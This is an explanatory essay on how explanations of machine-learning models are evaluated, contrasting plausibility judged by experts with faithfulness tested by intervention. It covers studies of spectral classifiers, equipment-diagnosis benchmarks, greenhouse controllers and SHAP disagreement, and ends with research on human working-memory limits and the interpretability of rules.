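Language models can describe the features that a catalogue misses. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that several copies of GPT-5 working together wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of a protein model. A method that finds a description for every feature can't identify the ones that have no biological meaning, so the descriptions need a separate test. Simon and Zou devised such a test for descriptions written by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had Claude predict from each description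 how strongly the feature would respond to various proteins, then compared the predictions with the actual responses. A description that passes this test accurately describes when the feature responds, but only an intervention on the protein model can show whether the model uses the feature.

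## Scoring explanations against expert judgement

Most explanations of a model's predictions are simpler than a catalogue of its internal features. An explanation may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, or the reasoning that a language model writes alongside its answer. Researchers often evaluate such explanations by how well they match specialists' judgement. They may count how many highlighted inputs specialists consider relevant, compare the explanation with a written protocol or reference answer, or ask specialists to rate its accuracy or clarity. These procedures all measure plausibility, so an explanation can score well without being faithful to the model.

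### Counting agreement with an expert list

Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model Explainer*, studied models that classify soil, milk, banknotes and other samples from their spectra. Each spectrum shows how much radiation a sample gives off at each energy, and each chemical element produces peaks at known energies. The researchers divided each spectrum into zones and called a zone plausible if it contained a known signal that should help with the task, and implausible if it contained only background.

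An explanation ranks the zones by their importance to the model. Its agreement rate at depth $k$ is the share of its top $k$ zones that are plausible:

$$\text{agreement}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[z_i \in \mathcal{Z}_{\text{plausible}}\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is the zone in place $i$, and the term after the sum is 1 if that zone is plausible and 0 if it isn't. In an invented example, a soil spectrum has plausible zones for calcium, potassium and iron, and two background zones.

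| Ranking of the zones | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calcium, background 1, iron, potassium, background 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B: background 1, calcium, iron, potassium, background 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Averaged over the five depths, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.50. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use the area under the curve of agreement rates, which also rewards an early match. The scores for A and B mean little without a baseline. Three of the five zones are plausible, so a random ranking would score 0.60 on average, only a little below A.

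The score also depends on where the experts draw the zones. Suppose the iron zone runs from 6.0 to 6.8 kiloelectronvolts, and an attribution method gives its highest score to a point at 6.85. That point counts as background, but if the experts had ended the zone at 6.9, the same attribution would have agreed with them. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, SMX, scores whole zones. They compared it with SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values. SHAP scores single points, which the researchers then had to assign to zones. They acknowledge that SMX's agreement with the expert list depends partly on how well they drew the zones.

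The researchers measured faithfulness by blanking out the zones in each method's order of importance and recording how much the model's predictions changed. On neural networks, SMX's ranking agreed with expert judgement significantly more than SHAP's did, but SHAP's was significantly more faithful. Someone choosing by expert agreement would therefore have picked the method that described these networks less accurately. The comparison covers only eight datasets, and the researchers found no significant difference in faithfulness on the two other types of model.

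Two of the neural networks were no better than a rule that always predicts the most common class. One classified 44% of test samples correctly, compared with about 70% for that rule. Explanations of such models tended to treat noisy background as important. Ribeiro and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should check a model's accuracy before interpreting it. But if a model relies on noise, a faithful explanation must show this, which lowers its agreement rate. Yet a method that ignored the model and always listed calcium, potassium and iron first would get a perfect score for the first three places.

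### Rating a language model's reasoning

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out what is wrong with industrial equipment. Engineers had developed 118 rules over seven years for air handlers, chillers, pumps and other machines. Each rule describes a combination of sensor readings and lists the faults or repairs a technician should consider. The researchers turned these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, so a correct answer agrees with the engineers' written protocol. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of 29 models, answered 77.8% correctly.

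De Silva and colleagues also collected the models' stated reasons, because a correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. Five experts rated 27 rationales by Mistral Large from 0 to 10, judging whether each used the right engineering principles and matched how a technician would think about the alarm. The ratings were mostly favourable, with a reported consensus of about 85% at a threshold of 8.

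In one of the exceptions, a pump's motor had run at its average output for two hours although the pressure was well off target. The model's rationale was fluent, but it treated the steady output as a sign that the pump was working normally and attributed the problem to the pressure sensors. An expert scored it 2 out of 10 because the steady output was the main symptom, and the rule is meant to catch a motor that should be changing speed but isn't.

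To test whether models evaluate the conditions at all, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the rules, changing "more than" to "less than", and added the option "None of the above". For example, one rule describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. In the reversed version, it draws less than 5 kilowatts, which is normal for a chiller that is off, so the original answer no longer fits and "None of the above" is correct.

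| Answers to reversed questions | Original answer (now wrong) | None of the above (correct) | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

The researchers later extended the test to eight models, and none chose the correct option more than 24% of the time. The experts' favourable ratings were for rationales from Mistral Large, which was not one of the eight. It would probably have failed too, since two other models from the same company did, as did the most accurate model overall. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

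The models' failure could partly reflect a general tendency to avoid "None of the above". Asking the original questions with the right answer removed would measure this effect. Other results support De Silva and colleagues' view that models recognise the rules as familiar templates. When the researchers rewrote the symbolic conditions as ordinary prose, 17 models lost 4.2 percentage points on average. The leading models lost only about 2 points when the researchers masked words that the conditions shared with just one of the options, so they were not simply matching words. Models also tended to do very well on some rules and very badly on others, but this is weaker evidence because differences in difficulty between rules would produce the same pattern.

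For an unaltered rule, a model that checks the readings and a model that has memorized which repair usually goes with such a rule can produce the same explanation. Their answers differ only when the readings change, so the experts could not have discovered the problem by reading the explanations more carefully.

### When raters disagree

An expert's rating of an explanation is also hard to interpret if another expert would have rated it differently. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, measured how much experts agreed about explanations of automatic controllers in greenhouses, buildings and a chemical plant. The controllers, which are not learned models, simulate the coming hours and choose the cheapest plan that stays within set limits, so they can respond to something that hasn't happened yet. In one example, the heating came on at 5:30 a.m. because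 the greenhouse would otherwise have cooled to 17.5°C by 10:30.

Seven people rated the explanations from 1 to 5: four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists. The average ratings were middling, from 3.08 for usefulness to 3.43 for clarity. To measure how far the raters agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Suppose two raters give one explanation 4 and 4, and another 2 and 3. If disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings, $D_o$ is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. The four ratings form six pairs, whose squared differences average 11/6, so $D_e$ is about 1.83. Alpha is therefore $1 - D_o/D_e = 1 - 0.5/1.83 = 0.73$. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when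 they agree only as much as expected by chance.

On greenhouse scenarios that the raters had in common, alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. An alpha of 0.12 means that two ratings of the same explanation's accuracy differed 88% as much as two ratings picked at random. Naagarajan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the raters' different priorities, since theorists want mathematical rigour and operators want practical advice. That may explain the disagreement about trust, but accuracy should depend less on taste. Three of the seven raters were not control engineers and may have had little basis for judging accuracy. Alpha also tends to be low when all the explanations are about equally good, because raters then have little difference to agree on.

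An explanation's accuracy can be hard to judge from its text alone. In the sample explanation of the heating, 18°C is a safety limit. But in the paper's full specification of the greenhouse, the lower safety limit is 14°C, and 18°C is the bottom of the preferred range. A rater who didn't check the specification could easily give the explanation full marks.

The researchers argue that people agree more about which of two explanations is better. When asked which explanation better identified the root cause of an action, raters chose the new method over LIME, an older attribution method, 68% of the time, and over SHAP 71% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the new explanations are more convincing on average, but it doesn't show much agreement between raters. If every vote had a 68% chance of going to the new method, two raters would choose the same explanation only 56% of the time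 ($0.68^2 + 0.32^2$), compared with 50% if they chose at random.

The experts who rated the maintenance rationales did not agree closely either. Their kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.22 to 0.28 depending on the pair, largely because one rater's scores differed from the others'. De Silva and colleagues call this moderate agreement, although elsewhere in the paper they call a kappa of 0.40 only fair. The low kappa is compatible with the 85% consensus because two raters will often agree by chance when most ratings are high, and kappa discounts chance agreement.

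Choosing better-qualified raters might help, but experience with a machine doesn't seem to guarantee that someone can recognise a good diagnosis of it. De Silva and colleagues gave 40 of their questions to nine engineering practitioners, who answered 45% correctly on average. More than half of the questions were about air handlers or chillers, and the four practitioners who reported working with those machines got 42% of the 40 questions right.

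### Same prediction, different reasons

Even if all experts agreed, their scores could reflect the choice of model more than the quality of the explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. All five had similar average accuracy, between 79% and 83%. The study then compared the models' SHAP attributions on the test cases where all five predicted the same outcome, about 68% of the total. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the inputs' importance identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

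The correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 77% of the pairs, the explanations differed on at least one of the top three inputs, which are the ones people are most likely to look at. For the same people in census data about income, the main inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation in the explanations of boosted trees, and education, sex and age in those of logistic regression. A labour economist who expects education to matter would score the logistic regression's explanation higher, although each explanation might be faithful to its own model.

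Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, because trees can represent interactions between inputs and a linear model can't. Some of the gap may come from estimation, because the study calculated SHAP values exactly for the trees but estimated them by sampling for the logistic regression. With LIME, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In another experiment, boosted trees trained twice with different random seeds had identical attributions. This is weak evidence of stability, because XGBoost's default settings involve no randomness and the two models were probably the same.

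Researchers could try to avoid experts altogether and measure faithfulness directly, but the available measures also conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a constructed model that has four inputs and gives a score of 20 when all of them are present. Removing one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. They compare three attributions:

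| | (12, 3, 2, 1) | (2, 4, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest-ranked inputs | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Average squared error in predicting the effect of removing one input | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Score when only the top two inputs remain | 1 | **7** | 6 |
| Score after removing the top two inputs | 6 | 5 | **1** |

Each attribution is the best by one criterion, shown in bold. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input. The second has the highest sufficiency, meaning that its top two inputs alone preserve more of the score than the top two of any other attribution. The third has the highest comprehensiveness, meaning that removing its top two inputs eliminates most of the score. The criteria can conflict because inputs work in combination. Removing input 1 has by far the largest effect of any single removal, but inputs 1 and 2 by themselves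 produce a score of only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "these inputs mattered" is an incomplete claim. It could mean that the inputs were enough to produce the prediction or that the prediction depended on them, and the right test depends on which is meant. The setting sometimes helps to decide. American lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and the official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice must therefore give the model's actual reasons, even if they are absurd, regardless of what a loan officer thinks the reasons were.

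### Training a model to give the right reasons

Experts who find the wrong reasons in an explanation may want to correct the model. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed training networks to be "right for the right reasons" by adding a penalty on their explanations. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2$$

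An expert sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if input $d$ should not matter in case $n$, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative, which serves as the explanation, is the slope of the network's output with respect to that input. The penalty therefore grows when the output is sensitive to an input the expert considers irrelevant. CREDO, the method for imposing expected causal effects, works similarly but lets the expert specify slopes other than zero.

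In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by having a program look up the right reasons in the scientific literature. Their networks predict people's age from brain scans that show how strongly the activity of 81 brain regions is connected. The data came from 613 people, most scanned more than once. In each round, the program analyses networks from several training runs and keeps the explanations that recur and pass a faithfulness test. It turns each explanation into a question, such as how a certain connection changes with age, without revealing what the network does. A language-model agent then searches for published evidence.

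The evidence defines a range of acceptable values, and the target is the acceptable value closest to the network's current one. In the paper's example, a network's predicted age rises with the strength of a connection, with a slope of +0.12, while the literature supports a negative relation. If the evidence establishes only that the slope should not be positive, the target is 0. The program doesn't copy a number from the literature. Training then minimises

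$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_j \alpha(w_j)\,\max\left(0,\; \delta_j - \varepsilon_j\right)$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the distance between the network's current explanation and target $j$, $\varepsilon_j$ is a tolerance, and $\alpha(w_j)$ gives more weight to targets with stronger support. If the distance is the plain difference, a slope of +0.12 with a tolerance of 0.02 contributes 0.10 times its weight. The program keeps the new network only if its explanations are closer to the targets, its accuracy has not fallen too far and its other behaviour is about the same.

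Qiao and colleagues compared the result with networks trained on randomly chosen targets and on targets with the directions reversed.

| | Average error (years) | Claims confirmed on new data | Faithfulness | Agreement with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.54 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Random targets | 4.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Reversed targets | 4.62 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Targets from the literature | 4.38 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

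The literature-based targets gave the best result in every column. But random targets achieved about half of the reduction in error, so much of the gain in accuracy may come from adding constraints of any kind. The literature-based targets reduced the error by 0.08 years more than random targets did, which is less than the variation between training runs with random targets (about 0.12 years). Agreement with the literature rose only with the literature-based targets, which is encouraging, although the training rewarded something close to this agreement.

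A more basic weakness of penalizing explanations is that a network can satisfy the penalty without changing which inputs it relies on. Suppose an expert marks a yes-or-no input $x$ as irrelevant, and the network's output depends on it as $3x^2 - 2x^3$. The slope, $6x - 6x^2$, is zero at both $x = 0$ (no) and $x = 1$ (yes). Every case has one of these two values, so the penalty is zero and the explanation is exactly what the expert wanted. Yet changing the input from no to yes moves the output from 0 to 1, so the network still relies on it as much as possible. A network can also satisfy the penalty by switching to a correlated input that the expert forgot to mark.

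Language models pose a similar risk because developers can train their stated reasoning directly. De Silva and colleagues trained three small models on written rationales for questions about air handlers. Accuracy across all equipment types rose by 10.5 points for one model and 5.5 for another, and fell slightly for the third. A model could answer ordinary questions better because it has begun to check the readings or because it has learned more associations between rules and repairs. Reversing the conditions again would help to distinguish these explanations.

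### Changing the input that an explanation names

The most direct way to test an explanation is to turn it into a prediction about the model. If, according to the explanation, an input raised the output, lowering that input should lower the output. The tester lowers it, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the output falls. In the example with the yes-or-no input, one such test would reveal the network's dependence on that input, because the output jumps when the answer changes.

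The faithfulness scores in the brain-age study come from a test of this kind. Qiao and colleagues altered the feature named in each claim and checked whether the predicted age moved in the claimed direction, so a claim could pass whether or not an expert found it convincing. Claims drawn from a single training run scored 0.61, and only 11% were confirmed on new people and newly trained networks. Combining several runs raised the faithfulness score to 0.77 and the share confirmed to 45%. Discarding claims that were unreliable or failed a faithfulness test raised the figures to 0.85 and 65%.

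The test is especially clear-cut for the greenhouse controller because the whole calculation is accessible. If the explanation is that the heating came on because of a temperature limit, the program removes the limit and solves the problem again. If the new plan leaves the heating off and the temperature then falls below the old limit, the explanation was right about the cause. This result does not depend on whether the seven raters agree.

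Intervention tests can mislead too. Suppose a model refuses loans to people with low incomes or large debts, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites low income is correct, but raising the income alone doesn't change the decision, because the debts are still enough for a refusal. The tester would have to change both inputs, separately and together. The size of the change also matters. In the brain-age study, linear models scored at least 0.94 for faithfulness and boosted trees only 0.13, although the trees predicted age more accurately. One likely reason is that a tree's output changes in steps, so a small change to an input often has no effect.

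The altered case may also be one that never occurs, as with partial dependence. Connections in the brain vary together, so if only one is changed in a scan, the model's response could reflect how unusual the scan is more than how important the connection is. A partial remedy is to make equally large changes to inputs that the explanation doesn't mention and check whether changing the named inputs has a greater effect. Lu and colleagues did this with the amino acids of enzymes.

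Specialists must still decide whether a faithful explanation gives a good reason, and Qiao and colleagues warn that agreement with the literature is not clinical validation. Specialists can also help design the tests. An engineer who knows the chiller rule can state in advance which change in the readings should cancel the alarm, without reading the model's reasoning.

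## How much of a model a person can check

An engineer checking a single chiller rule has only a few conditions to consider, but the pneumonia model has 56 terms and COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin recommends sparse models for tabular data because people can handle "at most 7±2 cognitive entities at once". The figure comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, and some developers have built it into their programs. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early system for learning chess endgames that limited each definition to seven rules, plus or minus two.

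### Seven items or four

Miller reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people had to identify a stimulus, such as a tone, from a fixed set, and they began to make mistakes once the set had more than about six or seven members. In the other, people heard a list of digits or words once and repeated it immediately, and most managed about seven items. Miller suspected that the two numbers were similar by coincidence. Neither experiment measured how well people understand a rule, or whether they can find a mistake in one while looking at it.

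The memory limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items that a person handles as one unit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are three chunks for someone who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA, and up to nine for someone who doesn't. Miller described a colleague who could repeat about 40 zeros and ones after teaching himself to convert strings of them into ordinary digits.

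The psychologist Nelson Cowan later argued that seven is too high, because people in such tests silently rehearse the list and group its items. When experiments prevented both, adults typically remembered three to five chunks. Rudin cites Cowan's 2010 review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, alongside Miller's paper in support of "7±2", although the review argues for a lower limit.

### A model that stays on the page

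A reader can look back at a printed model, so they have to remember only what isn't on the page, such as intermediate results. How much they have to remember depends on the form of the model.

Rudin describes a credit model that refuses a loan if any one of several conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. Even if the model has hundreds of conditions, a refused applicant needs to see only one that she meets. A credit specialist can also judge each condition separately, because each is enough for a refusal. Checking 300 conditions at two minutes each would take ten hours, but the specialist would not have to remember the others while checking one. An ordered list of rules is harder to check. The tenth rule applies only to people who did not meet any of the first nine, so the specialist has to work out who is left before she can judge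 it.

Additive models fall in between. A doctor can check each term's graph separately, but some errors appear only when she considers several terms together, as with asthma and wheezing. Rudin argues for sparsity partly because it lets people see how variables work jointly. Limits on memory matter most when a person has to check several terms at once.

Sparsity has other advantages that don't depend on memory. Rudin and colleagues mention that sparse models are easier to troubleshoot, easier to check for typing errors, and easier to reason about when an input changes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), while a form with three items has a 3% chance. But Rudin and colleagues add that a sparser model is not always more interpretable.

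### Rules about imaginary aliens

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed treating chunks as the basic units of an explanation and asked how their number, form and organisation affect people. Lage and colleagues tested some of these effects with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand to control the length and structure exactly.

Participants read rules about the food that an alien likes in various settings, or about the medicines that suit its symptoms. They performed three tasks:

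- simulation, where they worked out what the system would recommend;
- verification, where they decided whether a given recommendation followed from the rules;
- a counterfactual task, where they decided whether changing one observation would change the answer.

The first of these measures simulatability, or how well a person can work out a model's prediction from its inputs and description. The table shows how much longer correct answers took with each kind of complexity.

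| Change to the rules | Medicines (seconds) | Recipes (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. The effect of repetition was small enough to be due to chance. Counterfactual questions generally took the longest and produced the most mistakes.

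None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. However, the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who failed the practice questions. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained, so the result applies to people who could already do the task.

An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used only the verification task. Complexity again had little effect on accuracy, with two exceptions in the medical version, where accuracy fell as the rules got longer and rose as they introduced more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. Each extra line added more than three seconds, about three times as much as in the later study, so designers can't rely on a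 fixed time per line.

Lage and colleagues use "cognitive chunk" for any newly defined concept, whereas Miller's chunks were groups that people already knew. This difference may explain why new concepts made the task harder, even though chunks are supposed to make things easier. In one example from the earlier study, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. Participants had to learn this definition and then find where the rules used it. A cardiologist already knows what "heart failure" means, so the phrase may save her time. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity makes a difference.

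Lage and colleagues chose aliens so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge, but this also means that the study can't measure how well people compare a model with such knowledge. A participant could check that a medicine followed from the rules, but could not judge whether the rules made medical sense. The researchers leave the connection between these tasks and finding errors to future work.

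### Small models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice errors. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or all eight of the facts shown about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

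The two-input model was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The formula worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula priced at $1,516,000. The two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of this, far more than they would plausibly add to the price of a one-bedroom apartment.

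In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Seeing the formula improved their guesses about the model only when the model was small. People who saw the two-input formula guessed best, and the reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups. People who saw the eight-input formula guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

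People who could simulate the model better did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the small, clear model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although most would have done better to follow the model exactly. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake. Their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who saw no formula, as calculated from the published statistics. This effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and somewhat larger, about 0.3, in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The number of inputs had little effect on whether people corrected the mistake.

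This harm did not appear in the third experiment. Its participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, which may have made them look more closely at each apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, the difference was not significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

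The participants presumably knew that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, but many did not use this knowledge until something drew their attention to it. Checking the direction of the effect in the model would not have helped, because more bathrooms do usually raise the price. The size of the effect was wrong, and the model did not account for the number of bedrooms.

The researchers themselves had found the fault by reading the formula, where they noticed the large value assigned to a bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit it. Transparency can help someone looking for flaws before a model is used, even if it distracts someone using the model to judge one case after another. The experiments tested only the second situation, with laypeople and one type of model.

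### Whether expertise helps

Specialists may be able to check larger models because they have larger chunks. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four, but the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged randomly. The study had only one player at each level. Later studies confirmed the general pattern but found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.

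A lung specialist might read fever, cough and a raised white-cell count as one familiar pattern, where a layperson sees three separate inputs. This should help her most when she checks a model that combines inputs in ways she already recognises. She may have to work through an unfamiliar combination almost as slowly as a novice, even though that is when she most needs to decide whether the model has found something new or made a mistake.

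Experienced clinicians can fail to notice that a model is faulty. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study in which 457 American clinicians read short case histories and judged why the patients had acute breathing problems. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, for example one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps on the chest X-rays also showed which areas had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

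Heat maps are a weak form of explanation, however, because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example of a photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". By contrast, a clinician who saw the rule "if the patient is 80 or over, diagnose pneumonia" would probably object to it. The study therefore provides good evidence that heat maps don't protect clinicians from a biased model, but little evidence about models they can read.

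More detail can also increase trust without improving judgement. Lage and colleagues cite work by Bussone and colleagues, who found that very detailed explanations from a clinical support system made people trust it more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

### When a learned rule harms its reader

Ai and colleagues tested whether reading a rule makes people better or worse at a task. They define the effect of an explanation as

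$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{unaided}}$$

Here $C_{\text{explained}}$ is people's average accuracy on new problems after they study examples and an explanation based on the learned rule, and $C_{\text{unaided}}$ is their average accuracy after they study the examples alone. The explanation is beneficial if $E$ is positive and harmful if it is negative.

They propose that a rule helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns how many possible rules a learner would have to search through. If a program builds rules from $p$ concepts and $m$ templates, each with at most $j$ conditions, and everyone in a group can understand at most $n$ rules, the limit for that group is

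$$B = m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

Four templates, five concepts and two conditions give $4 \times 5^3 = 500$ possibilities for a single rule and 125 million for a set of three. Ai and colleagues predict harm when the space of possible rules is larger than $B$.

The second limit is the work of applying the rule, which they measure by counting the symbols a person would have to process at each step. In noughts and crosses, a board counts as 10 symbols (one for the board and one for each square), and finding a single legal move takes 34. They predict no benefit from a learned rule unless applying it requires processing fewer symbols than a solution that uses only the basic rules of the game.

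A good concept can reduce this work. To find a move that wins in two turns, a player could consider each of her moves, every reply and every move after that. The program learned a shortcut based on pairs, meaning two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The player looks for a move that leaves her opponent with no pairs and herself with two, because the opponent can block only one. This concept replaces a search, whereas the concepts in the alien experiments mostly gave readers another definition to look up.

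In one set of experiments, the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing territory on islands, so that fewer people would already know how to win. Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine more with the correct answers, and then answered the first 15 again in rotated or flipped form. During training, one group also saw explanations based on the learned rules. Compared with unaided learning, explanations inside the window led to significantly better performance and those outside it to significantly worse.

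The harm is an important finding because one might expect readers to ignore a rule they can't follow. But the first limit is hard to use in advance, since $n$ depends on the group and researchers have to estimate it by testing people. It also rests on the assumption that people learn by searching through possible rules, and someone who reads a finished rule may not search this way. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps the assumption about search and attributes the harm to a search too large for working memory.

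The experiments also measured how well people learned from correct rules, which is different from finding mistakes in wrong ones. A person who can't apply a rule is unlikely to criticise it well, but someone who applies it easily may still not question it, as happened with many of the people who saw the apartment formula.

### Short explanations with the wrong content

Counting rules or inputs ignores what they mean. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a measure that combines sparsity with meaning for concept bottleneck models. These models first identify concepts in an image, such as a black wing or an orange breast, and then use them to classify it, for example as a species of bird. Clarity is the harmonic mean of three quantities between 0 and 1:

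$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{A}}$$

$S$ is the share of concepts that the model leaves unused for an image, $P$ is the share of the used concepts that human annotators marked as present, and $A$ is the accuracy of the final classification. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for meaningless concepts.

The table compares three of their bird classifiers, which choose from 312 concepts. The numbers of concepts used are calculated from the reported sparsity.

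| Classifier | Concepts used per image | Share of them correct | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest | about 6 | 18% | 59% | 0.36 |
| Most accurate | about 51 | 15% | 83% | 0.33 |
| Clearest | about 11 | 54% | 78% | 0.72 |

The sparsest classifier's explanations are well within Miller's limit, but on average only about one in six of the concepts they contain is in the picture, so a birdwatcher would learn very little from them.

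Fifty people saw the concepts that a model had used for each of 30 images and judged whether its classification was right. Their average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with the share of correct concepts and 0.63 with sparsity. The reported significance levels imply that only eight models were compared, far too few to distinguish 0.97 from 0.94. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula gave the same correlation with trust, so combining the three quantities probably does not predict trust much better than the share of correct concepts alone.

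Trust also correlated at −0.47 with the models' accuracy. With eight models this could be chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more. Clarity therefore seems to predict how convincing an explanation is. Panousis and Marcos also point out that the measure needs images in which people have already labelled the concepts, and few datasets have such labels.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, call for experiments on how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time, to establish a counterpart to Miller's 7±2 for tabular data. They also propose grouping inputs into concepts with definite limits, so that a reader could handle several inputs as one chunk. For instance, "luxury property" might combine three inputs by requiring an area of at least 250 square metres, construction in 2020 or later, and a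 distance of no more than 2 kilometres from the city centre.

A single figure for tabular data seems unlikely to be very useful. In the later alien study, a new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, but in the earlier one it added only about as much as one or two. Any figure would have to be given for a particular task, form of model and level of familiarity with the concepts. Grouping also has a risk, because a familiar name can hide a mistake. An estate agent might accept "luxury property" as a sensible reason for a high price without noticing that the model's minimum area for one was 25 square metres. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the cognitive benefits they expect are still largely unproven in practice.

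### Choosing a measure

Researchers often estimate how well people can check a model from its length, the work of applying it, or the time people take with it. The experiments support each of these measures for a different purpose.

| Measure | What it predicted | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules or inputs | Response time, and how well people simulated a transparent model | Had little effect on whether people corrected the apartment model |
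| Work needed to apply a rule | Whether reading a correct rule helped people play | Untested on incorrect rules |
| Response time | How difficult people found a task | Complexity that added time seldom reduced accuracy |
| Share of correct concepts | How far people trusted a model | Trust did not rise with the model's accuracy |

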